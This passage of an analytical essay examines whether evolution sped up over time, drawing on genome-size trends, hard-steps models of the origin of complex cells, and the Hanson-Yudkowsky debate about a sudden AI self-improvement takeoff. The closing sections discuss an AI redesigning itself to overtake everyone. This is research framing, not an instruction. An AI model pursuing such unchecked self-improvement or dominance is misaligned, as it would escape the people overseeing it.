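| Tetrapods to primates | 375–65 | 931 to 2,215 | 250 |

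Chordates are the group that includes vertebrates, and tetrapods are the four-limbed vertebrates. On this measure, growth was slow for two to three billion years, very fast around the origin of vertebrates, then slower again. Markov and colleagues link the burst mainly to two whole-genome duplications in the ancestors of vertebrates.

An exponential curve accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of genome size and fits better than a simple hyperbola. A double exponential accounts for 98%. It has a third parameter, which always helps the fit, but the improvement is larger than one extra parameter would usually bring with nine independent points. The nine points here are not independent, because each group contains the next.

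Even if the double exponential is right, it has no singularity, and its acceleration is extremely slow by human standards. In the fitted curve, the doubling time falls from about 2.5 billion years at the origin of life to about 100 million years today. At that rate, the genome would have grown by less than a hundredth of one percent in the ten thousand years since farming began. Human history therefore cannot be a continuation of this curve. Putting both on one curve would require replacing DNA with some other measure when humans appear.

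The data have other weaknesses. The genomes come from living species, whose DNA has kept changing since their groups arose, so the smallest frog genome today may differ greatly from that of the first tetrapod. The doubling times also depend on the dates used. If animals arose 700 million years ago, which is within the range of recent estimates, rather than 1,250 million, the doubling time would be about 1.2 billion years before animals arose and 70 million years between the origins of animals and chordates.

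The choice of lineage introduces another selection effect. Markov and colleagues followed the line to mammals because increasing complexity is clearest there. Among bacteria and archaea, genomes have shrunk more often than they have grown. A trend along the line that led to us shows how our ancestors changed, but it is weak evidence that life in general was speeding up.

The biologist Alexei Sharov had earlier made a similar plot of five groups, after subtracting DNA that seemed to have no function, and considered only exponential growth. Markov and colleagues refitted his figures and found that they double about every 340 million years. Taken literally, a constant doubling time means that evolution along this line has not accelerated.

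Sharov extended the line backwards and, according to Markov and colleagues, dated the origin of life to at least seven billion years ago. With the refitted numbers, the line reaches a single base pair about 9.7 billion years ago. Since the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, Sharov and Richard Gordon later argued from this kind of extrapolation that life began elsewhere. But Markov and colleagues also fitted a double exponential to the same five points, and that curve levels off at about 6,000 base pairs in the remote past, never reaching one. So a date billions of years before the oldest data point depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

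A simpler explanation for the early date is that genomes may have grown faster at first. Sharov's oldest point is a genome of half a million base pairs 3.5 billion years ago. If life began on Earth, it took at most a billion years to reach that size. Starting from a single base pair, that would be about nineteen doublings, or one every 50 million years, which is several times faster than Sharov's later rate. So if life began on Earth and the later trend is right, genome growth must have slowed down after its beginnings.

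Markov and Korotayev have also fitted a hyperbola to the diversity of marine life over roughly the last 540 million years, when animals left abundant fossils. More kinds of animal might create more ways of living for others, which would supply the feedback that hyperbolic growth needs. The data are counts of a large number of genera and don't depend on anyone's choice of turning points. But they cover only about the last seventh of life's history, which leaves out the long microbial period.

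The fossil record is also biased towards recent times. Younger rocks are more plentiful and better preserved, so palaeontologists find more genera in them. They also usually count a living genus as present in every interval since its oldest known fossil, but an extinct one only up to its last fossil. Both effects make diversity appear to climb towards the present. Counts that correct for unequal sampling show a much flatter rise, so the diversity record is a doubtful example of hyperbolic growth.

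### Protein domains and the productive early period

By some measures, most of the innovation came near the beginning. Proteins consist of *domains*, sections that fold into their own shape and recur in many different proteins. Phil Goetz, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in 2009 that most protein domains existed before eukaryotes arose. If the hard part of evolution is inventing such basic components, evolution was most productive during the billion or more years in which nothing seemed to happen.

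Goetz cited *Nature of the Protein Universe* (2009), a survey by the structural biologist Michael Levitt of the protein sequences known at the time. Levitt found that the major groups of organisms share most families of single-domain proteins. Combinations of several domains differ much more between groups, and almost all newly discovered families were combinations. The sharing fits Goetz's claim, since the simplest explanation for a domain found in both bacteria and animals is that they inherited it from a very old common ancestor. But genes also pass between distant species, and a domain may have spread long after it first appeared, so the sharing doesn't prove the claim.

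Even if most domains were firmly known to predate eukaryotes, that would not be enough to show that the early pace was faster. Life began 3.5 to 4.2 billion years ago and eukaryotes appeared about 1.75 billion years ago, so the period before eukaryotes makes up 50 to 58% of the history of life. If 55% of domains were that old, the average rate of invention would have been about the same before and after eukaryotes appeared. If 80% were, the earlier rate would have been roughly three to four times the later one. Counting domains that arose early and later vanished would raise the early share further, but nobody can count them.

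Counting combinations of domains in the same proteins gives a different history. Animals have joined old domains in many new arrangements, so this count gives more weight to the later period. It is also closer to the process that Bellina and colleagues assume, in which a growing stock of parts makes ever more combinations possible. On that account, early microbes were building up the stock, and new parts could have evolved rapidly inside their cells while they changed slowly on the outside.

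## Why did complex cells take so long to appear?

About 1.7 to 2.5 billion years passed between the first life and the first cells with a nucleus. The change may have depended on a rare accident, the environment may have prevented it until late, or cells may have had to overcome some internal limit first. The wait has different implications under each explanation, and it is evidence about how fast later changes can go under only some of them.

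### When the wait ended

"The origin of eukaryotes" can mean the host lineage's split from other archaea, its merger with the bacterium, or the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, which already had a nucleus and mitochondria.

Kay and colleagues date the split to about 3 billion years ago and the last common ancestor to roughly 1.7 to 1.8 billion years ago. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists two older molecular-clock studies with similar dates for that ancestor. One gives a range of 1.68 to 1.87 billion years, and the other a maximum of 1.84 billion.

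If the wait ends with the host lineage instead of the last common ancestor, it lasted only 0.5 to 1.2 billion years. The choice of end point affects its length more than the error in any one date does.

### A rare event

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason for the time humans took to evolve to be similar to the Sun's lifetime, since evolution depends on mutation and selection, and the life of a star depends on nuclear physics. The two could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand.

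*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three possibilities Carter considered. Evolution might typically produce intelligent observers in far less time than the Sun provides, but then they should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. It might need about as much time as the Sun provides, but that would leave the match between the two times unexplained. Or it might need far more time, in which case most planets never have observers, and on the few that do, observers tend to appear late. Carter preferred this last possibility.

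It implies that at least one change on the way to humans was a *hard step*, a change expected to take much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) describes such a step as a lucky combination of random events that would eventually happen given unlimited time, but probably not in the time available. The origin of eukaryotes is a popular candidate because all living eukaryotes descend from one ancestor.

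Suppose complex life requires two steps in sequence, with mean waits of 50 billion and 5,000 billion years, and planets stay habitable for 5 billion years. Both steps happen in time on only about one planet in 20,000. On those planets, the first step takes 1.64 billion years on average and the second takes 1.68 billion, although the second is a hundred times harder.

The waits are nearly equal because each step has a constant and very small chance of happening in any given year. Even the easier step would not have happened on about 90% of planets after 5 billion years. A success within that period is therefore almost as likely to come in one year as in any other. The dates of the two steps are like two random points on a line, which divide it into three stretches of equal average length. Each step therefore takes about a third of the 5 billion years on average, leaving a third at the end.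 Making a step harder reduces the number of planets that succeed but hardly changes the dates on those that do.

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) uses Carter's model to show that, with n hard steps in a habitable period of length T, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and so does the time left at the end. Hanson's later post, *New Hard Steps Results*, reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to steps whose yearly chance starts near zero and rises in proportion to the time elapsed, and to histories that can branch along many alternative paths.

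The steps are equally spaced only on average. In the two-step example, the wait for a given step has about a 25% chance of lasting more than 2.5 billion years and a 19% chance of lasting less than half a billion.

A long wait is evidence against the step being easy. If the mean wait were 100 million years, a wait of a billion years or more would happen about once in 22,000 cases. But we can't tell from the wait whether the mean is 50 billion years or 5,000 billion. We also can't infer a growth rate from it, because in the basic model nothing accumulates during the wait, so the step is no more likely in the last year than in the first.

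How much longer Earth will remain habitable gives an estimate of the number of hard steps. Carter originally assumed that the biosphere would last as long as the Sun in its present form, about another 5 billion years, and so suggested only one or two steps. Later climate models reduced the remaining time to about 1 billion years, because the Sun is slowly brightening. Watson (2008) gave a best guess of four steps, and Carter's later paper suggested five or six. The uncertainty is large. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis whose 95% confidence interval extends to twelve steps.

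### Observer selection

If intelligent life requires eukaryotes, every observer lives on a planet where eukaryotes appeared, however improbable that was. We therefore can't infer from their appearance on Earth that it was likely.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues included this selection effect in a Bayesian calculation, which assigns probabilities to different mean waits and updates them on the observed dates. They divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps happen within Earth's habitable period. As the mean waits grow, both probabilities shrink in proportion, so their ratio approaches a constant above zero and extremely long mean waits remain possible. Without this correction, the calculation makes it almost certain that all the transitions would happen within 100 billion years.

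In one version, with three transitions (the origins of life, eukaryotes and intelligence), they began with a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of completing all three in time. The update lowered this probability to about 0.2%.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed mean waits of up to ten billion billion years and gave every order of magnitude the same probability. If the upper limit were 40 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that the chance of success exceeds one in ten. They consider such a limit unrealistically low, but they base that judgment on how little is known about how the transitions happened. We cannot tell from the fossil dates whether the wait was long or enormously longer.

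Some philosophers also think our existence is evidence that observers are common. The *self-indication assumption* gives a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Under this assumption, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model strongly favours steps that happen reliably. They are reluctant to adopt the assumption because it would also favour almost any bizarre theory that predicts enough observers. The dispute matters a great deal for estimates of how common intelligent life is, but much less for how fast change happens after a step, because there may be no growth before the step whether it is common or rare.

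Hard steps can even produce a record that appears to accelerate. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended the hard-steps model to include disasters that undo a transition. Suppose a disaster destroys a certain stage of life every 100 million years on average. Life can get past that stage only if the next step comes before the next disaster, so on successful planets the successful attempt typically takes about 100 million years or less, even if the step would take many billions of years on average without disasters. If more complex life is more fragile, the gaps between successful steps get shorter towards the present, even though no step has made the next one easier.

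A different date for the first eukaryotes would barely affect the rare-event explanation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that even if eukaryotes were 3 billion years old, the average wait for them to evolve could still be more than 1,000 billion years. That could be ruled out only if eukaryotes had appeared within some tens of millions of years of becoming possible. Evidence that they arose twice would be much more informative, because two independent origins would be very unlikely if the step were extremely hard.

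### A closed environment

Carter rejected a short typical time partly because "it is hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. Mills and colleagues (2025) reply that Earth scientists can think of many reasons. They argue that eukaryotes may have been fairly likely to evolve once conditions allowed, and that there may have been no hard steps.

Mills and colleagues' main example is oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthesis began to accumulate. It stabilised near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. They compare oxygen levels over this history with the minimum that different kinds of life need.

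| What needs the oxygen | Minimum, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably contained enough |
|---|---|---|
| First eukaryotes | 0.001–0.4% | from 2.4–2.2 billion years ago |
| First animals | 0.1–1%, disputed | disputed |
| Permanent human settlement | 53–59% | from 420–400 million years ago |
| Fire in the open air | about 88% | from 420–400 million years ago |

Early eukaryotes probably used oxygen for respiration and for making steroids. If so, they could not have evolved during roughly the first half of Earth's history, when the atmosphere contained almost no oxygen, however easy the step to complex cells might otherwise have been.

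Oxygen in the air doesn't fully explain the wait. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes appeared 400 to 730 million years after the first lasting rise in oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that a combination of conditions, such as nutrients, temperature and the movement of continents, explains the timing better than any one alone. If the ancestor turned out to be 2.2 billion years old, most of the lag would disappear and the case for oxygen would be much stronger, but if it were 3 billion years old, the rise of oxygen in the air could not explain the wait. The host lineage could be older than the rise in oxygen without raising the same problem, since its first members may not have needed oxygen.

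Mills and colleagues also dispute that a single origin implies a rare event. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out, or the first eukaryotes may have filled the available niches and so prevented later origins. They point to the amoeba *Paulinella*, which acquired a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, the fossil record would almost certainly not show this second acquisition.

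Some of the oldest supposed eukaryote fossils might likewise come from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea, though this is speculation. The biologists Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle suggested something similar, but called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that modern eukaryotes drove such relatives to extinction. The *Paulinella* case shows that a single surviving origin is weak evidence that a step was difficult, but it doesn't show that eukaryotes arose more than once.

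Hanson's reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that each known transition might have waited for suitable conditions. Its main objection is that the large transitions are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps similar to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, but a series of environmental delays would produce it only by coincidence.

The spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the gaps would average about 0.9 billion years and would typically differ from that average by about 0.8 billion. Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so they are more regular than the model predicts. That could be chance, since there are only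 four gaps. It could also reflect how people chose the candidates, because some authors use even spacing to test whether an event was a hard step.

Hanson also argues from the apparent emptiness of the universe. If no step up to humans was hard, something else must explain why we see no civilisations spreading through space. Perhaps very few planets have the right starting conditions, or almost no civilisation ever expands. Mills and colleagues allow that Earth's starting conditions may have been unusual. They add that searches for extraterrestrial technology have covered too little of the sky for their failure to be surprising, although this explains why we haven't detected faint radio signals better than it explains why we haven't seen civilisations that visibly transform whole galaxies.

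The environmental explanation can still depend on a rare event. If oxygen was unlikely to rise in time, its rise was a hard step in geology instead of biology. Mills and colleagues think photosynthesis probably made the rise happen sooner or later, but acknowledge that this is uncertain. They propose to test the idea by studying other planets. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common among Earth-like planets that are old enough.

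Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a model in which land vertebrates and intelligence became possible only late in Earth's history. This made short waits more plausible, but the model still gave more than 60% probability to rates at which intelligent life would arise less than once in a trillion attempts. As before, this result depends on assuming from the start that extremely long mean waits are possible.

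The criticism has nevertheless had an effect. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) presents the account by Mills and colleagues as an alternative to the hard-steps model. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says the criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's "grabby aliens" model of expanding civilisations, which relies on an assumption about how evolution proceeds.

### An internal threshold

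Cells may instead have stayed simple because their own design limited their energy supply, as Nick Lane and William Martin argued in 2010. Bacteria make much of their usable energy across their outer membrane. When a cell doubles in width, its surface area increases fourfold but its volume eightfold, so each unit of volume has half as much membrane to supply it.

A bacterium could fold extra membrane inward to produce more energy, but Lane and Martin argued that it would also need copies of its genes nearby to control energy production, and that maintaining those copies would use up the energy gained. Mitochondria have lost most of their original genes, so a cell can have many of them without maintaining a full bacterial genome in each. Lane and Martin estimated that this allowed a 200,000-fold expansion in the number of genes a cell could express.

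On their account, bacteria could evolve by ordinary selection for billions of years without producing a complex cell. Escaping the energy limit required one cell to live permanently inside another, which they considered very improbable. The energy argument therefore explains why the merger mattered, but it relies on a rare event to explain when complex cells appeared.

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch disputes the energy limit. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022) compares the fastest known growth rates of 934 species or similar groups. If large bacteria were short of energy, they should grow more slowly than small ones. But among 118 bacteria that feed on organic matter, growth is about 1.9 times as fast for each tenfold increase in mass. Across five groups of single-celled eukaryotes, growth is about 38% slower for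 the same increase. The largest bacteria grow nearly ten times as fast as any eukaryote of similar size.

*Evolutionary Scaling Relationships in Cell Biology* (2022), a book chapter by Lynch, reports that a cell with ten times the volume takes about nine times as much energy to build, with no visible jump in energy between bacteria and eukaryotes. Lynch and colleagues suggest that larger eukaryotes grow more slowly because they have smaller effective populations. In a small population, chance has more influence on which mutations spread, so slightly harmful ones accumulate more easily.

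These data are strong evidence against a simple shortage of membrane in large bacteria. They are weaker evidence against the rest of Lane and Martin's argument. A bacterium may grow quickly because it has few genes to maintain, so its fast growth doesn't show that it could support a eukaryote's genome. Size also accounts for only about 12% of the variation in growth rate among bacteria, and the trend doesn't appear in photosynthetic bacteria.

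The order of events is a more direct test. If mitochondria supplied the energy that complex cells needed, most of the complexity should have come after them. Kay and colleagues' dated gene duplications suggest instead that the host already had some complex features when it took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. If that order is right, the merger can't explain the whole wait, whenever the last common ancestor lived.

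Muro and colleagues proposed a different threshold in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025). They compared the lengths of genes and proteins across 6,519 living species. Protein length increases with gene length in prokaryotes, but in eukaryotes average protein length levels off at about 500 amino acids, while genes keep getting longer through added DNA that doesn't code for protein.

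Muro and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of finding useful proteins. There are twenty standard amino acids, so each one added to a protein multiplies the number of possible sequences by twenty. They compare this to a phase transition in a search algorithm, where a small change in the size of a problem can make a manageable problem practically unsolvable. Extra non-coding DNA offered a way around this limit because cells could use it to control when and where existing genes were active.

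In their model, genes lengthen by a roughly constant percentage, both before and after the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that average gene length doubled every billion years. Anyone who knew the limit and measured gene length could have predicted roughly when proteins would stop growing. Someone who looked only at the outward form of cells would have seen almost no change before then. The change in cells would be abrupt even though genes kept lengthening at about the same percentage rate.

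The evidence for this account is indirect because it comes from living species, whose genes have changed for billions of years since their lineages separated. The model also doesn't explain why crossing the threshold should produce a nucleus or mitochondria. The proposed date for the transition is about 2.6 billion years ago, between the origin of the host lineage and the last common ancestor. An earlier date for eukaryotes would require faster gene growth or longer genes at the start, and a later one would require the opposite.

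Crossing a threshold also doesn't guarantee that evolution will stay fast. In *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* (2007), Koonin proposes that each major transition begins with a burst of extremely rapid evolution, in which genetic material mixes freely through exchange between organisms, recombination and fusion. Stable lineages then form, mixing declines and evolution slows dramatically. Koonin's evidence is that the main groups of eukaryotes, like those of bacteria and animals, seem to appear suddenly and without intermediate forms.

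The usual explanation is that the groups separated within a short time and that billions of years of later mutations have obscured the order in which they did. In both explanations the groups diversified quickly, but only Koonin's requires a different kind of evolution during the burst. If Koonin is right, evolution would be much slower after a transition than during it.

### Which explanations say anything about later speed

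If eukaryotes depended on a rare event, their late arrival is no evidence about how fast later changes would be, since a lucky accident could precede a fast process or a slow one. The delay would matter only if the next change also required a hard step, in which case the expected wait would again be billions of years. Hanson thinks humanity's next stage doesn't require one. If humans do spread visibly through space, he expects them to begin in far less than a million years, which is much too soon for another hard step like the earlier ones.

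If an unsuitable environment delayed complex cells, the total wait mostly reflects how long the environment took to change. The lag after conditions became suitable is better evidence of how fast evolution could then proceed. For eukaryotes, that lag was at most about 730 million years if oxygen was the only barrier. But the environment wasn't wholly external to life, because photosynthetic bacteria produced the oxygen that made larger and more active organisms possible. Early life could speed up later life in this way, although the pace depended on the chemistry of oceans and rocks.

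If a measurable quantity was regularly approaching an internal threshold, its early growth rate can help predict when the change will come. How fast things move afterwards depends on what the change makes possible, which has to be studied separately. If crossing the threshold required a rare merger, as Lane and Martin believe, even the date becomes unpredictable.

The wait would be most informative if eukaryotes required a great many small changes, none especially unlikely. A thousand successive steps averaging 2 million years each would take 2 billion years, and chance would typically alter that total by only about 60 million years. The length of the wait would then be a good measure of how fast natural selection was working. The billion-year assembly that Kay and colleagues describe is compatible with this account but doesn't establish it. The measured speed would still be that of natural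 selection among microbes, and would apply to a later process only if that process had similar limits.

Whatever caused complex cells to appear, evolution did not generally speed up right away. Another 0.9 to 1.2 billion years passed before the first animals appeared, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's remark that single-celled eukaryotes mattered little.

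## What did Yudkowsky and Hanson infer from the history of life?

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. They called such a sudden jump "foom". Both used the history of life as evidence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments.

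In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson said he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact, and that long-term trends were suggestive but not strong evidence about the future. Hanson thought the next stage of growth would take a few years at most to arrive, and that the economy would then double every week to month. That is far faster than the decades or centuries that Astral Codex Ten attributes to him.

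The main dispute was whether a single hand-written AI program would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Raising an estimate from 1% to 10% takes evidence that is about eleven times as likely if the jump is coming as if it isn't.

### The first replicator

Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* begins with the nine billion years before the Earth formed, when "nothing much happened". Stars formed and burned out, but long-lived stars didn't pass on their traits. How common something was depended on how often it formed by chance and how long it lasted. The first *replicator* was a molecule or set of chemicals that made copies of itself, which gave it another way to become common.

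Copying alone wouldn't have changed much. Yudkowsky supposes that the first replicator had one chance in 10^30 of forming and then made ten billion copies. Someone looking at things at random would then be ten billion times as likely to find one, but the chance would still be only one in 10^20. Copying errors mattered far more. A few faulty copies were better at copying themselves than the original, so they became more common and then produced errors of their own. Each round of evolution therefore started from the best results so far instead of from scratch.

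Yudkowsky measures improbability in bits, where each extra bit halves the chance. A forty-bit design would turn up by luck about once in a trillion trials, and a thousand-bit design would need about 10^301 trials, more than could ever take place in the universe. But if evolution could reach the thousand-bit design in a hundred steps of ten bits, each useful enough for selection to keep, each step would take about a thousand trials and the whole design about a hundred thousand. This is why a cumulative search can break so sharply with everything before it, provided a path of useful intermediate steps exists.

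Yudkowsky argues that someone who had watched only stars and rocks could not have predicted a squirrel by extending any trend, and would have found the idea absurd. To predict one, they would have had to work out what copying errors lead to. Yudkowsky doubts he would have managed this himself, and says he might have expected the replicators to fill their tidal pool and stop. Hanson accepts this history, adding only that life probably began before the Earth did, which would shorten the quiet period.

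The example shows that a long uneventful record can't rule out a complete break, but a single case can't show how often such breaks happen. The replicator also wasn't fast by later standards. The first cells with a nucleus took roughly another two billion years to appear, so Yudkowsky's example of a break in the trend is also the beginning of the slow start. A new kind of search can be far better than blind chance and still be too slow to count as a fast takeoff.

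### Slope, resources and efficiency

*Life's Story Continues* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tries to explain why evolution moves faster at some times than at others by splitting its speed into three parts. *Slope* is how many better designs lie close to the present ones, and how much better they are. *Resources* are what evolution has to search with, such as the number of individuals in a population. *Efficiency* is how much useful searching a given amount of resources produces, which depends on how the search works.

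One change can affect more than one of these. If an adaptation lets the same land support more animals, resources increase, and more mutations appear in each generation. Yudkowsky guesses, without doing the mathematics, that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of the population until every nearby mutation gets tried. If so, the feedback from population size to speed would be weak, since growing from a million individuals to a billion would make evolution only 50% faster.

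Yudkowsky then goes through the main changes in the early history of life. The entry for efficiency is implied by his account of sex.

| Change | Main effect | Did it change the search process? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Slope: molecules inside one boundary share the benefits of their work and can specialise | "A matter of taste" |
| DNA | Slope: information no longer has to be stored in the molecules that do the chemical work, and more of it survives copying | Yes, at least in part |
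| Cells with a nucleus | None worth noting | No |
| Sex | Efficiency: selection now works on new combinations of two parents' genes | Yes, the clearest case |
| Animals | Slope: cells with the same genes can do different jobs | No |

Yudkowsky gives no reason for dismissing cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes). A commenter on *Life's Story Continues* pointed to Lane and Martin's argument that the energy from mitochondria made much larger genomes possible, which would have allowed many new designs. Whether or not energy was the reason, eukaryotes did evolve larger genomes and eventually gave rise to animals, so by Yudkowsky's own standard they probably changed the slope a great deal.

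Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky knew what the cell boundary was for, since keeping chemicals in a small space also makes them react faster. The reply, apparently his, accepted that the boundary's immediate advantage was probably just that it stopped molecules drifting away, and that its effect on later evolution was an accident.

Because changes to the search process are rare, Yudkowsky expects slope to explain most of the record, with one innovation opening the way to others. Nerve cells, for example, let one side of a body signal to the other, which may have made large moving animals possible. He also says that evolution can accelerate without any change to selection. If having more genes creates more opportunities to improve them, the slope gets steeper as evolution proceeds. Hanson agrees that an innovation's importance depends on much more than whether it changes the search process.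 An accelerating fossil record would therefore not be evidence that evolution was improving its own methods.

Yudkowsky's explanation for why such changes are rare is that selection can't favour a change for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later. The change has to benefit its carriers within a generation or two, or it disappears. So its rarity doesn't show that better search processes are hard to find, or that they would achieve little.

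Some commenters thought Yudkowsky overstated this, because the long-term benefit often comes with a short-term one. Offspring that differ from their parents are harder for the parents' parasites to infect, and the venom genes of cone snails mutate unusually fast. If such cases are common, evolution has changed its own methods more often than Yudkowsky supposed, and the changes have had less visible effect.

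In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky describes natural selection, and later the human brain, as working at a roughly constant rate while their products accumulated faster and faster. An AI that could redesign itself would use what it produced to improve its own ability to design. If history accelerated this much without that feedback, he argues, it should accelerate far more with it.

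How much the feedback speeds up growth depends on its strength. Suppose that without feedback, designs improve at a constant percentage rate, so dy/dt = s·y. If the designer's power also rises in proportion to y, the equation becomes dy/dt = s·y², which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. If the designer's power rises only with the logarithm of y, as Yudkowsky guessed for populations, the result is a double exponential, which has no singularity.

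Yudkowsky's own illustration is weaker still. He imagines a wheelbarrow that moves at a constant speed, then makes its speed proportional to the distance it has already travelled, which produces ordinary exponential growth.

Feedback can also die out. Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to find more improvements, its total gain might go from 20% to 24% and then 24.8%, but never past 25%. We can't tell from the history of life which of these cases AI resembles, because on Yudkowsky's account almost nothing in that history had the feedback in question.

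### A sceptic meets the first brains

*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans but have never seen an intelligence. The Believer expects brains with language to design complex machines within centuries or millennia. The Skeptic can just about imagine brains being 50% faster than natural selection. Since evolution has a head start of about four billion years, brains at that speed would need another eight billion to catch up, and the Sun would have swollen by then. The Believer has in mind brains a thousand times faster than natural selection, which would catch up in about four million years.

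The Skeptic objects that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a hand axe is far less impressive than a dividing cell. The Skeptic also argues that testing a design takes millions of trials in the real world, and that larger brains must eventually bring diminishing returns. Brains also have no *ribosomes*, the structures that build proteins in cells, so they couldn't make what they designed. And if humans could do all this, chimpanzees should be able to do it nearly as well.

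The Believer's answers are mostly poor. The Believer says brains will "think of a way" to make things. Asked how brains could avoid all those trials, the Believer says "abstraction", meaning that the success of one design reveals something about designs nobody has tried. This is the right answer, but the Believer can't explain how it works. Yudkowsky also makes the Believer's boldest prediction absurdly timid. The Believer predicts that a billion years from now, brains might take only ten years to design a machine with a thousand parts.

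The Skeptic's main argument is that brains will take millions of years because every complex design so far has. This follows only if such designs would take that long to find by any method, but much of the delay came from how natural selection searches. It tests variants by letting organisms live and die and can't rule out a whole class of them in advance, whereas an engineer can reject thousands of bridge designs with one calculation. The *New York Times* made the same mistake about flying machines in 1903, even though its editors had seen engineers at work.

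The Skeptic is right that ideas need hands, tools and materials before they become machines. The Skeptic's prediction would also have been right for almost every animal with a brain. The dialogue is effective because its readers already know that humans are the exception.

One could write the same dialogue about the first cells with a nucleus. A Believer would predict that such elaborate cells were about to transform the planet, a Skeptic would point to the slow record so far, and the Skeptic would be right for about another billion years. Anyone can write such a parable whether or not a sudden AI takeoff is coming, so it provides none of the elevenfold evidence needed to get from Hanson's probability to Yudkowsky's.

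The cause of the speed-up may not recur either. Brains overtook natural selection largely through abstraction, which human researchers can already do. To outpace them, an AI would need other advantages, such as thinking faster, copying itself or changing its own design. These might be enough, but we can't use the success of brains over natural selection to estimate how much they would help.

Yudkowsky seems to have accepted most of this. A reader of *Surprised by Brains* asked how it differed from a surface analogy and got the reply, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." The reply is almost certainly Yudkowsky's, since another commenter then wrote that "Eli freely admits" the point. That commenter thought the parable made radical change look possible but not probable.

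In a further comment, Yudkowsky said the purpose was to counter the habit of dismissing whatever sounds absurd. He added that he chose his analogies using knowledge that the analogies didn't contain. If so, that knowledge has to support the forecast, which the analogies only illustrate.

### Tested concepts and new causes

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky argues more generally that we shouldn't trust a trend to continue after a change in whatever produces it. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, so it is a poor guide to a world in which minds running a million times faster do the engineering. He thinks that with something so new we can only reason about causes, and that this supports only rough conclusions, such as that progress should speed up.

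Hanson answered in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether a similarity is superficial depends on the question. A hammer and a mask might have similar colours and textures, which is irrelevant to carrying them but important if you want to hang them on a wall. A comment, apparently by Hanson, on Yudkowsky's earlier post *surface analogies and deep causes* likewise objects that similarities may look superficial to one person but causal to someone who knows the right concepts. Every new event differs from the old ones, so Hanson preferred concepts that researchers had tried out on many past cases. Economists had spent decades doing this with their theories of growth, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his theory of optimisation largely by himself.

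In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that the choice of which cases to group together can settle the answer in advance. Treating human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as four examples of one thing comes close to assuming that the fourth will resemble the others. He contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that it has killed other people. The other is to know that a chemical in it stops nerves from controlling muscles, and only this method works on a case with no precedent.

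The hemlock example supports Hanson as well. We can trust the chemical explanation because chemists have tested their understanding of such molecules many times. Reasoning from causes is reliable when the causal theory has a good track record, and Yudkowsky's didn't have one yet.

Hanson had already tried to test it in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (June 2008). He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how deeply they change the search. On this reading, a new search process, such as natural selection or human culture, should increase growth the most. Improvements to an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should come next, followed by all other innovations.

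He compared this ranking with five events that stand out in the fossil record.

| Event | Billions of years ago | Improvement to the search process? | Wait until the next event (billion years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Bacteria in filaments | 3.5 | No | 1.7 |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | No | 0.7 |
| Eukaryotes with sex | 1.1 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Animals | 0.6 | No | – |

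At most two of the five improved the search process, and none started a new one. Hanson concluded that the record didn't strongly support the ranking, though he acknowledged that it was too poor for a close match.

The dates are an even weaker test than that, because they show when things first appeared, not how fast evolution was going. If we use the waits between events as a rough measure of speed, the two shortest waits come after the two improvements to the search process, as Yudkowsky's theory would predict. But two events picked at random from the first four would be followed by the two shortest waits one time in six. We can't decide the question either way from five events that palaeontologists happen to find striking.

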